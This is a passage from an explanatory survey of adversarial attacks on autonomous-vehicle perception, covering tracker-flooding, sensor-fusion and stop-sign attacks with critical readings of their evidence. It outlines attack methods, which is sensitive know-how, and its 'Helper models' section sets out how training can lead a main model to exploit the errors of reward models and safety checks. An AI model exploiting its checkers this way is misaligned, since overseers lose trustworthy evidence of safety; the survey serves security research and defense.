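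These results are strong evidence about the tracker but weaker evidence about cars. An attack counted as a success if the real car's box no longer matched its old entry, and no crash was required. The attack also ran entirely on recorded video, with a pattern computed for each frame. A printed patch can't be turned off after three frames, though a projected pattern can. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a later hijacking attack that used a projector at night.

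Researchers have also physically attacked trackers that follow a single target. heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* reports that researchers at UC Irvine printed patterns on umbrellas to mislead drones that follow a person by camera. They call this a distance-pulling attack and presented it at a security conference in 2026.

### Filling the tracker's memory

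A cap on boxes protects duplicate removal, but the tracker also keeps objects from earlier frames. Ma and colleagues exploit this by dividing the image into regions. The attack fills one region with false boxes for H frames, until the tracker has added them all to its list, then moves to the next. It returns to each earlier region for one frame before R frames have passed, so the tracker never deletes the false objects.

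With H = 6 and R = 60, the scheme allows up to 55 regions. If the detector can report at most 100 boxes per frame, the tracker could in theory end up with 5,500 false objects, and it has to compare every new box with all of them. In a test with a common tracker and YOLOv5, processing a frame took 1,082 milliseconds under this attack, compared with 411 for the best attack on the detector alone and 199 for Phantom Sponges. A car going 30 miles per hour covers 14.5 meters in that time, about its braking distance.

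Ma and colleagues then added the measured delays to a simulation of Baidu's Apollo. They simulated two situations, another car changing lanes and an intersection with a stop sign, and ran each ten times for every tracker. On average, the simulated car crashed in 95 percent of runs with SlowTrack, 41 percent with the best attack on the detector alone, 20 percent with Phantom Sponges and none without an attack. The gap is convincing evidence that the tracker is the better target for an attack on timing. It is weaker evidence of how easily someone could carry out the attack, which requires the detector's parameters and faint changes to every frame. A version with a visible patch caused an even longer delay, but only in an initial digital test.

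Lowering R would make both false objects and hijacked ghosts disappear sooner, but it would also make simple hiding attacks much easier. With R = 5, an attack that hides a stop sign in 90 percent of frames has a 59 percent chance of hiding it in five given frames in a row. With R = 60, the attack would have to hide the sign in 60 frames in a row, and the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Limiting the total number of tracked objects would instead bound the delay, but false objects could then crowd out real ones. Ma and colleagues left defenses to future work.

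### Good perception scores and a bad plan

The planner receives a list of objects and has to rely on it being roughly right. Engineers check this by comparing the list with the objects' real positions and computing average scores. Suppose ten cars are in view for 20 seconds and the list is updated ten times a second, producing 2,000 entries. If one car is missing for 1.5 seconds, the list is still more than 99 percent complete. How much the omission matters depends on whether the car is parked across the street or about to cross the planned path.

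Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the worst errors of this kind. They left the images alone and changed the list of objects directly:

maximize m(ŷ, y) subject to r(τ) < 0

Here y is the real sequence of scenes and ŷ is the sequence that the planner receives. The score m measures how closely the two agree, with 1 for a perfect match. τ is the resulting drive, and r falls below zero if the car breaks a driving rule, for instance by colliding with another car. The aim was to find the highest-scoring perception that still causes a failure.

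The search starts from a bad error and gradually improves it:

1. Remove one car at a time for the whole drive, and note which removals cause a collision.
2. For each of these cars, find the shortest gap that still causes one, by repeatedly halving the range of possible start and end times.
3. Put some of the missing detections back, with small errors in position and direction. Keep the change if the score rises and the car still crashes, then repeat.

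Sadeghi and colleagues applied this to two planners in five simulated situations, including overtaking, turning at a junction and following another car. They first tuned the system to cope with the typical errors of a modern camera-LiDAR detector. The search still found sequences of errors that made the planners fail, even though the perception output scored very highly on standard metrics. One of these metrics added a penalty for the longest gap in a car's detections, because a tracker can bridge short gaps but not long ones.

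The study also found that these failures are isolated in the space of possible errors. Random testing would therefore rarely find one, and a high score on a large test set is weak evidence that there are none. An attacker would also have trouble causing them. The study fed the errors directly to the planner, which doesn't require producing an image. Using a patch seen by a moving car's camera to make a detector output one particular sequence of small errors is much harder.

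## 2021 onward: Sensor fusion, ensembles and cross-checks

Engineers usually answer these attacks with redundancy. A camera and a LiDAR work on different physical principles, so a sticker that fools the camera may not affect the LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state the strongest version of this hope, which is that as long as one sensor is unharmed, some fusion rule can always get the right answer by relying on it. An attacker would then have to defeat every sensor at once. But engineers have to choose the rule before they know which sensor an attacker will target.

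### Either sensor or both

Suppose that an attack fools each sensor 10 percent of the time, and that the sensors fail independently. The outcome depends on how the system combines their reports:

| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 10% |
| Two sensors, accept what either reports | 1% | 19% |
| Two sensors, accept only what both report | 19% | 1% |
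| Three sensors, majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, each rule for combining them protects better against one kind of attack but worse against the other. Adding a third sensor makes both kinds less likely to succeed, because two of the three sensors must then fail at once.

If one object fools both sensors at once 8 percent of the time, while each sensor still fails 10 percent of the time, then under the "either" rule hiding succeeds in 8 percent of cases, instead of the 1 percent expected if the failures were independent. The second sensor hardly helps. Independence is a fair assumption for ordinary faults, since mud on a lens doesn't affect a laser, but an attacker will look for objects that fool both sensors.

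Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found only six that covered attacks at the level of sensor fusion. Sixteen of the 48 propose a multi-sensor defense, often without evidence that it would stop the attack studied.

### One shape for two sensors

Stickers barely affect a LiDAR, and lasers aimed at a LiDAR had not been shown to fool camera models. Cao and colleagues therefore changed an object's shape, which affects both the picture and the laser measurements. Their attack works as follows:

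1. Start with a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone, whose surface consists of small triangles.
2. Place it in a recorded road scene, and compute how the camera would picture it and where the laser pulses would hit it.
3. Compute how moving each corner of each triangle would change the confidence of the camera model and the LiDAR model.
4. Move the corners to lower both, by at most 2 centimeters along each axis. Turn and shift the cone at random between steps so that the result works from many positions.

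The third step is hard for LiDAR because the models first sort the laser points into cells and compute averages for each cell. A point is either in a cell or not, so there is no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this preprocessing with a smooth approximation, much as the attack on thermometer encoding had done.

They tested two LiDAR models and two camera models from Apollo and Autoware in 100 recorded scenes, with the object 7 meters ahead. They counted an attack as successful only if both the LiDAR and the camera model missed the object. This is a strict test, because no rule for combining the two models' detections can restore an object that neither detected. The attack succeeded in every scene with the altered cones and benches, and in 91 to 97 percent of scenes with the toy cars. Random dents of about the same size in a cone succeeded in only 8 percent, so the attack worked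 because the shape was optimized, not because the cone looked worn.

The physical evidence is good but comes from separate, partial tests. On a real road, a car's LiDAR detected a 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. To test both sensors together, the researchers had to use a miniature road and a small printed cone, which both models missed in 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Nobody drove a full-size car with both sensors toward a full-size cone. The attacker also needed the models' parameters, although toy cars altered to fool one of the four pairs of models also fooled another about 75 percent of the time.

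Cao and colleagues also tried some simple defenses. The best one smooths the camera image and the LiDAR data. It lowered the attack's success rate to 66 percent without harming normal detection, but they didn't adapt the attack to it. They suggest adding radar as a third sensor but warn that an object's shape affects radar too. Khan and colleagues describe a later study in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

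Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, did without the models' parameters. They used a language model to edit a text description of a pedestrian, such as the clothing or a bag in the hand. A generator turned each description into a three-dimensional figure, and software inserted it into recorded driving scenes 5 to 15 meters ahead. The language model received only the confidence scores of a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR fusion detector, and had 100 rounds to lower both:

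| Pedestrian figure | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Random edits | 14.1% | 35% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Edits guided by both scores | 68% | 96% | 64% | 65% |

For ordinary figures, the two detectors fail independently, as hoped. With random edits, the fusion detector also misses nearly every figure that the camera detector misses. This may be partly because the search keeps the best of many tries, which favors figures that fool both. The fusion detector also uses the camera image, so the two are not fully separate. In the last row, each detector fails so often that independence would hardly help. These results come from simulation, with a new figure for each of 50 moments, and nobody has built any of the figures.

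### Through the camera alone

Apollo and Autoware used late fusion in these tests, in which each sensor's model produces its own list of objects and fixed rules merge the lists. Many newer models combine the sensor data earlier, inside one neural network. BEVFusion is a common example, and *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes its steps. One part of the network extracts features from the camera images and another from the laser points. The model projects both sets of features onto a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene seen from above, and joins them cell by cell. The final part of the network finds the objects on the joint map.

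This design lets a bad input from one sensor spoil good information from the other. Suppose a model computes its score for "car" as 0.3 times a camera feature plus 0.7 times a LiDAR feature, and reports a car if the score exceeds 5. For a real car, both features are 10, so the score is 10. If the camera fails and its feature drops to 0, the score is 7 and the model still reports the car. But if a patch pushes the camera feature to −15, the score falls to 2.5 and the model misses the car, even though the LiDAR data are perfect. A low weight on the camera gives little protection unless something also limits how extreme its features can become.

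Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six fusion models in this way. They first searched for the parts of the image where an attack would have the most effect, by optimizing a pattern together with a mask and penalizing large masks. In four models, the sensitive areas were mostly the objects themselves. In both versions of BEVFusion, they covered the whole scene, including the road. The researchers then placed one patch on the road to hide everything near it, and another on a single object to hide only that object:

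| Model | Patch on road: mAP before and after | Patch on object: its score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
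| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

In every model, the patch on the object pushed the object's average score well below 0.3, the minimum score at which the models report an object. LiDAR reduced the damage only slightly. The score fell by 79 percent on average in the fusion models and by 90 percent in the camera-only model.

The road patch is more alarming because it can hide pedestrians who were not there when the attacker designed it, but it worked on only two of the six models. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image-processing network. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, while most of the others use a convolutional network, which has a more local view. When they retrained one BEVFusion model with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas shrank toward the objects. Engineers can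 therefore remove much of this weakness without adding a sensor.

These results have limits. The researchers tested the road patch on recordings of a single scene, with the car waiting at a traffic light. In a further test, a 3×5 meter patch had a strong effect at 7 to 9 meters and none at 10. For the physical test, the researchers photographed three people near a printed patch but combined the photographs with LiDAR data from an older recording of people standing in similar places. The average pedestrian score fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

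On ordinary data, the LiDAR half of the Peking University model reaches an mAP of 0.649 alone, and adding the camera raises this to 0.679. The designers gained three points of accuracy but gave attackers a second way to attack the model. A driving system still needs cameras to read signs and lights, but it doesn't have to let camera data override LiDAR data on whether something solid is in the road.

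*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports nearly the opposite, that camera-only attacks have limited effect on cars with several sensors, and treats LiDAR as the part that most needs protection. The two findings are compatible if the fusion designs differ. Cheng and colleagues concede that under late fusion, their attack would change only the camera's list, and its effect would depend on how heavily the rules weight that list.

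*Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) compared attacks on one sensor with attacks on two in a simulator. Patches on vehicles lowered a camera-only bird's-eye-view model's mAP for cars from 0.22 to zero. A related model that combined camera and LiDAR data still reached 0.20 under camera patches, and fell to zero only when the researchers also put a specially shaped object on each vehicle's roof. LiDAR seems to have helped a lot, but the paper doesn't give that model's score without an attack, so how much the camera patches lowered it is unknown.

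Attackers can also use the surroundings to fool camera-based bird's-eye-view models. Gupta and Passerone describe two such attacks. AdvRoad uses posters that blend into the road surface and make the models detect objects that aren't there. SABER places objects near a vehicle instead of on it.

### Tape over a sensor

Fusion also assumes that the system knows exactly where each sensor points. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift Attack, in which an attacker sticks a special tape over a car's camera or LiDAR. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) notes that both sensors are within reach from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape, but gives no success rates.

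Even a small shift could matter. If the tape turns a camera's view by 2 degrees, a pedestrian 30 meters away appears about a meter to one side. If the pedestrian is half a meter wide, the camera's box no longer overlaps the LiDAR's box. A system that accepts either sensor's report then counts two pedestrians, and one that requires matching reports from both counts none, even though both sensors detected the same person.

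Software can try to detect misalignment between a camera and a laser scanner by checking whether edges in the picture line up with edges in the laser data. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested this with artificial misalignment. Correction from a single frame failed even when the misalignment was mild. Combining several frames revealed severe rotations, but not reliably enough to set a safe rule for when to apply a correction.

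### What to do when sensors disagree

A system can compare its sensors' outputs instead of merging them, and raise an alarm when they conflict. In the results by Li and colleagues, exactly one of the two detectors missed the pedestrian for 23 percent of ordinary figures and 36 percent of adversarial ones. This suggests that an alarm for every disagreement would go off for almost one in four ordinary pedestrians, but not for the 64 percent of adversarial figures that both detectors missed. A real system would wait for a disagreement to last several frames, which would remove many false alarms but would not help when both detectors miss the pedestrian.

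A cross-check protects only the quantities that both sensors measure well, so an attacker can also falsify the others without making the sensors disagree. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a box in the image corresponds to a long wedge of space, called a frustum. In the frustum attack, the attacker uses a laser to create false LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum. The camera also detects a car in that direction, and the system accepts it at the wrong distance. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack worked on LiDAR-only models and several kinds of fusion, and got past three defenses designed against false laser points: CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher.

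The check also has to account for what each sensor could have seen. If the LiDAR detects a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, a parked van may be blocking the camera's view. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) points out that security-aware fusion relies on an estimate of each sensor's field of view. An attacker who corrupts this estimate could make a suspicious missing detection look like the result of an ordinary obstruction.

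Checks across time have a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues attacked a model that combines each frame with the one before. The model still had an mAP of 0.15 for cars when they altered only the latest frame, but this fell to zero when the patch was in every frame, as it would be on a real vehicle. Earlier frames help against a brief flash of light, but not against a sticker that corrupts them all. Checks of context, such as whether a speed limit sign belongs beside a crosswalk, fail once the attacker changes the whole scene consistently.

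Cheng and colleagues note that a conflict between camera and LiDAR may reveal an attack without showing which sensor to trust. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes estimating the probability that the sensors disagree, and tracking objects separately with each sensor before merging the results. This should keep one sensor's errors out of the other's record, leaving the system an uncorrupted record to fall back on. It can't help when an object is missing from both records.

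### Ensembles and mixtures of experts

An ensemble applies the same idea to models by having several networks process the same image and vote. This is cheaper than adding sensors, but attacks often transfer between networks trained on similar photographs, so the networks tend to fail together. Suppose an attacker has a copy of one of three networks, and an attack that fools it has an independent 60 percent chance of fooling each of the others. The attack then wins a majority vote 84 percent of the time, since it fails only if it fools neither of the other two.

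An attacker with access to every network in an ensemble can treat them as one large network and follow the gradient of the combined score. Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of attack defeats combinations of weak defenses, including some designed to complement each other.

Researchers have therefore tried to make the networks differ. In 2019 Pang and colleagues trained the members of an ensemble to disagree about which wrong labels were most plausible. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke this defense, one of thirteen in their study, largely by running a standard attack for longer. DVERGE, also from 2020, trains each network to resist the patterns that fool the others. This made attacks transfer less well between members, but the DVERGE paper still adds adversarial training to withstand strong white-box attacks.

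Simple geometry suggests that diversity gives an ensemble limited protection. Suppose that several networks are equally hard to fool and that their gradients are at right angles, so a change that fools one has no effect on the rest. An attacker can still fool them all by moving along the sum of the gradients. With M networks, a change of a given L2 size in that direction moves each score 1/√M as far as a change aimed at that network alone, so fooling four networks takes only twice the change needed for one, and fooling nine takes three times as much. Under an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately, the protection can vanish, because if each network relies on different pixels, the attacker can change all of them by the full amount.

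Gradients that point in opposite directions would protect better, because fooling one network would make another more certain of the right answer. But this is possible only when there are few networks. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles, the average over all pairs of gradients from ten networks can't be lower than −0.11.

A mixture-of-experts model also contains many subnetworks, but a small network called a router sends each part of an image to only one or a few of them, instead of having them all vote. This allows a much larger model for about the same computation. Puigcerver and colleagues found in 2022 that such models were more robust on ImageNet than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. They also proved that the advantage depends on the routing and the data, and that robustness can decrease when the experts chosen for an image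 compute very different functions. Diversity among the experts can therefore be a weakness, since a small change to the image may switch it to an expert that gives a different answer.

The router is also a new target. AdvMoE, from 2023, found that ordinary adversarial training works poorly on convolutional mixtures of experts because the router and the experts don't adapt well to each other. Training the two alternately used less than half the computation per image of an ordinary network, but improved robust accuracy by only 1 to 4 points.

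### Helper models

The same question arises when one AI model checks another. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for making advanced AI safe depend on helper models, which train or check a main model. A common example is a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. The argument runs as follows:

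1. All current machine-learning systems that solve hard problems can be exploited, and this probably includes the helpers.
2. Training changes the main model in whatever way raises the helper's score.
3. Some of the easiest ways to raise the score may be to find inputs that the helper wrongly rates highly. Training then works as an adversarial attack on the helper, even if nobody intends one.
4. The main model therefore learns to exploit the helper's errors, and the helper's approval stops being evidence of safety.

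Evidence for the first step comes from image classifiers and from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. KataGo's strong average play did not protect it from an opponent that searched for its weak points.

The best reply is that the third step needs a search, and developers can control how much searching happens. If they use a helper only as a final check, its score never shapes the main model. The main model then can't learn to get past the check by trial and error, and may not know what it will test. FAR.AI accepts much of this, rating the risk of exploitation as high for reward models but only low to medium for auditing tools.

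But developers can recreate the search themselves by retraining until a model passes. Suppose a final check catches 90 percent of unsafe models, and developers train a new model whenever one fails. If all the models are unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is 65 percent. A final check stays informative only if developers use it rarely or change it each time. The check should also be trained on different data from the main model, which makes transfer less likely.

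FAR.AI prefers safety methods that still work when the helpers are vulnerable, but in 2023 it had research directions rather than a finished design. It estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35 percent chance that they would never solve it.

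## 2023 onward: Tests on whole driving systems

Before 2023, researchers who hid stop signs from detectors usually counted only the frames in which the detector missed the sign. That year, Wang and colleagues tested whether the strongest of these attacks would make a car drive past the sign.

### A simulated car that always stopped

The researchers printed the attacked signs at full size, set them up beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 meters away down to 4. They divided that distance into nine stretches and measured how often a detector found the sign in each. Then they drove a simulated car toward a simulated stop sign. The simulator can provide a perfect detection in every frame, so software deleted detections at random, at the rate the detector had missed the printed sign at that distance. For example, if the attack had hidden the printed sign in 60 percent of frames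 between 15 and 20 meters, the simulated car lost 60 percent of its detections over the same stretch. The car's tracker, planner and controllers received only the remaining detections.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack by Zhao and colleagues, a later version of RP2 aimed at detectors, and a 2022 attack called FTE. They tested five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, with ten runs for each setting. Model-level success ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 percent, but the car never crossed the stop line.

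The attacks mostly worked at distances that mattered less for braking. Zhao and colleagues' attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53 percent of frames overall. But between 15 and 20 meters, just before the braking point at 30 miles per hour, the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames, which is more than enough for the tracker to keep the sign on its list.

The figure of 71.2 percent for RP2 against YOLOv2 also overstates the attack's effect. YOLOv2 is an old detector, and averaged over the nine stretches, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4 percent of the time, so the attack added only about 5 points. YOLOv2 never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 meters, and between 10 and 20 meters it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

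### Aiming at the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Their method, SysAdv, changes two things about the images on which the attacker optimizes the pattern.

The first change in SysAdv is to draw the sign's sizes in the image in the proportions that occur as a car approaches. Earlier attacks that used expectation over transformation drew sizes evenly from a range, which gives large signs too much weight. A sign of real width L at distance D appears s = L·f/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. A sign that is 20 pixels wide at 45 meters is therefore 30 pixels wide at 30 meters and 60 at 15. At constant speed, the car takes as long to go from 45 meters to 30 as from 30 to 15, so sizes from 20 to 30 pixels occur in as many frames as sizes from 30 to 60. In general, the number of frames near size s is proportional to 1/s².

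The second change restricts the distances SysAdv optimizes for. It excludes those where the car is already too close to stop, since detecting the sign no longer matters there, and those where the detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign.

In simulation, RP2 patterns were much better at hiding a sign from farther away when they were optimized only for smaller sign sizes. Patterns optimized for signs from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 99 percent of frames at 4 to 5 meters, where the car can't stop in time, but in only 1 percent at 15 to 20 meters. Patterns optimized for 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 7 percent of frames at 4 to 5 meters and 81 percent at 15 to 20 meters.

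With the redesigned signs printed and filmed as before, these are the shares of runs in which the car crossed the line:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
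| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average rises from zero to about 70 percent. Speed matters a lot because a slower car can start braking later, so the attack must keep working closer to the sign. At 25 miles per hour it had to work at 10 to 15 meters, where the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4 percent of frames. The 10 percent in the table came from a further version with a smoother pattern.

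The table leaves out YOLOv2 at the two higher speeds and YOLOv3 at the highest. Wang and colleagues say they included only settings in which the unattacked car always stopped, which implies that it sometimes failed to stop in the omitted ones. Yet they reported no violations at any of these speeds in their first set of results. For YOLOv2, some failures are more plausible than none, because it can't detect a sign more than 20 meters away.

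Their own further tests show that their statement that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" is also too strong. They tried the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, with three other tracker settings and two braking strengths. The car ran the sign in 18 percent of runs on average, and in half of the runs in one setting. All the violations happened with the gentler braking, 3.4 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car needs 36 meters to stop from 35 miles per hour. Braking at 6 meters per second squared shortens this to about 20 meters, which gives the detector much more time to find the sign before the car has to brake.

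Results also depended on the type of object. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt in an average of 47 percent of runs with the original design and 82 percent with the redesign.

With only ten runs per setting, a car that stops every time could still have a true violation rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Deleting detections at random probably also makes the original attacks look weaker than they are, because misses in real video tend to occur in many consecutive frames, which makes a tracker drop a sign. The attacker had the detector's parameters throughout.

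### Four cars on a parking roof

The same five researchers and a sixth then borrowed or rented four recent consumer cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The cars read traffic signs with a camera and show them to the driver. The researchers don't say which four of these five models they used: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

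The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized the attacks on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them transferring to the cars. RP2, FTE and the attack by Zhao and colleagues had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. Optimizing each on both detectors gave six versions. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one reads both, which makes five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations to test. For each combination, the researchers drove toward the sign three times from about 50 meters away, on the empty top level of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it. The test didn't involve a car braking for a sign on its own.

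In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly all three times. In the other two, the attack fooled the car all three times. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer in the original papers. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the original papers counted frames on research detectors and this test counted a car's approaches to the sign. FTE fooled one commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four cars in this test.

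Both successful attacks targeted stop sign recognition in the same car, the one that reads both kinds of sign. One was RP2 built on Faster R-CNN, and the other was the attack by Zhao and colleagues built on YOLOv5. When the researchers swapped the two substitute detectors, both attacks failed. Nobody could have predicted this from the original papers, in which RP2 had the lowest transfer rate of the three attacks, at 18.9 percent.

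The average of 6.67 percent understates what an attacker could achieve against a particular car model. In the stop sign tests on one model, two of the six versions worked. Someone who owns that model can try all six in an afternoon and keep the best one, which may then work on every car with the same software. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" isn't justified, because the estimate counts every car sold by the five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

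### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and unexpectedly found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They parked each car, held up a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. These cars had stored the sign's type and location, and they cleared the entry only after passing that location. An ordinary tracker drops an object after about three seconds at most.

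The design makes sense for drivers. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onward, so the car has to hold the number until it gets there. But it also changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose that the approach to a sign gives the car m separate chances to register it, and that an attack succeeds at chance i with probability fᵢ. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

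hiding = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With equal probabilities, appearing is never harder than hiding, because the product in the first line is at most f₁ (the other factors are at most 1) and the chance of at least one success is at least f₁.

The paper's example divides a car's approach into two halves. An attack never works in the first half and always works in the second, so its model-level success rate is 50 percent. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails at the system level (0 × 1 = 0), because the car detects the sign in the first half and keeps it in memory. An appearing attack always succeeds (1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1), because the car detects the false sign in the second half and adds it to memory. The gap is also wide when the success rate is constant. With five chances at 50 percent each, hiding succeeds in 3 percent of approaches and appearing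 in 97 percent.

Researchers normally measure an attack's success over stretches of road, so Wang and colleagues had to convert stretches into chances to register the sign. If the car can detect the sign from distance d, drives at speed v and needs time t to register a sign, it has m = d/(v·t) chances. If the researchers measured n stretches, each stands for m/n chances, so its success rate is raised to the power m/n in the product.

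They applied this to printed signs over the last 30 meters, with an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, FTE's from 47.5 to 5.2 percent, and that of the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues from 87.1 to 45.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack had looked much weaker than their hiding attack when measured by frames. With memory included, its success rate was 87.6 percent. On detectors the attacker didn't have, it was 64.2 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the hiding attack.

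These estimates depend heavily on t, and nobody knows its value. The shortest time the researchers showed a sign was one second, which was always enough for the cars with memory to register it. For example, suppose an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time at every distance against a car that can detect the sign from 30 meters and drives at 30 miles per hour. The attack hides the sign in 79 percent of approaches if the car needs a full second to register it, but in only 1 percent if the car needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged across 20 values of t in this range. The formula also multiplies the chances at each distance as if they were independent, but an attack that works at 25 meters in a given light will probably work at 20 meters too, so real hiding attacks may do better than the formula predicts.

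Memory also can't fully explain the failures on the roof, because the one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. In most of the 30 combinations, the pattern may not have transferred to the car's detector.

The slow driving also helped the cars. The roof had a speed limit of 5 miles per hour, at which a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30. A car with memory therefore had six times as long to detect the sign once as it would have had at 30. Three runs per combination also show little about reliability, since three successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of 37 percent. The attacks dated from 2018 to 2022 and did not include SysAdv, which had done much better in simulation but hadn't been shown to transfer.

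The tests covered only attacks that hide signs, which is their most important gap. According to the researchers' own analysis, a car that remembers signs is much more vulnerable to false ones. For such a car, a defense against hiding has to recover the sign only once during the approach, while a defense against false signs has to work every time. For attacks that change one sign into another, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which the researchers left for future work. If it does, the driver sees the reading taken closest to a speed limit sign, and otherwise the one taken farthest away.

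### Which modules and failures researchers have tested

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose their 21 studies of vehicle failures from 9,748 search results covering 2017 to January 2024. Thirteen test attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models, and one on prediction and planning. None tests attacks on localization, the module that determines where the vehicle is, or on control. Eighteen concern cars and three drones, and most took place in simulators.

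The large number of attacks on object detection only reflects where researchers looked. Image models were the natural place to start because ready-made attacks on them already existed. The count therefore can't show that object detection is the most vulnerable part of the vehicle, as some have concluded.

The studies show a few typical paths from a model's error to a vehicle's failure:

| Error in the model | Result for the vehicle | Example |
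|---|---|---|
| Wrong steering angle | Leaves its lane or the road | Printed patches that look like dirt on the asphalt |
| Missed object | Collision | A patch on the back of a truck, disguised as an advertisement |
| False object | Brakes, stops or changes lanes | A small 3D-printed object at the roadside that a LiDAR model takes for a car |
| Wrong class | Misjudges a traffic light | A laser that puts a colored stripe into the camera image |

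In most of the studies, the attacker chose the error to produce a particular failure. One team painted lines on a road so that the predicted steering angle changed from left to right, which sent the car the wrong way in a bend. In the remaining studies, the attacker caused any error they could and observed what the vehicle did. The first approach is more effective but requires more knowledge of the vehicle. A little knowledge may be enough, as in SysAdv, where braking distance and the detector's range are both easy to estimate from outside the vehicle.

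Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has studied why some attacks on a model don't make the vehicle fail. In the stop-sign studies, the reasons were the tracker and the sign memory. Both are ordinary engineering features, added for the driver's comfort or to bridge a missed frame, and they work only for objects that stay still or move predictably. Many systems have no such buffer for steering commands.

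Nguyen and colleagues tested small research cars in which a network predicts a point on the road ahead and a simple controller turns that point into a steering angle. The system keeps no record of earlier frames. When they projected false lane lines onto the track, the steering deviated strongly. The false lines added almost nothing to the processing time, so a monitor that checks only for delays would miss them.

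### Modular against end-to-end driving

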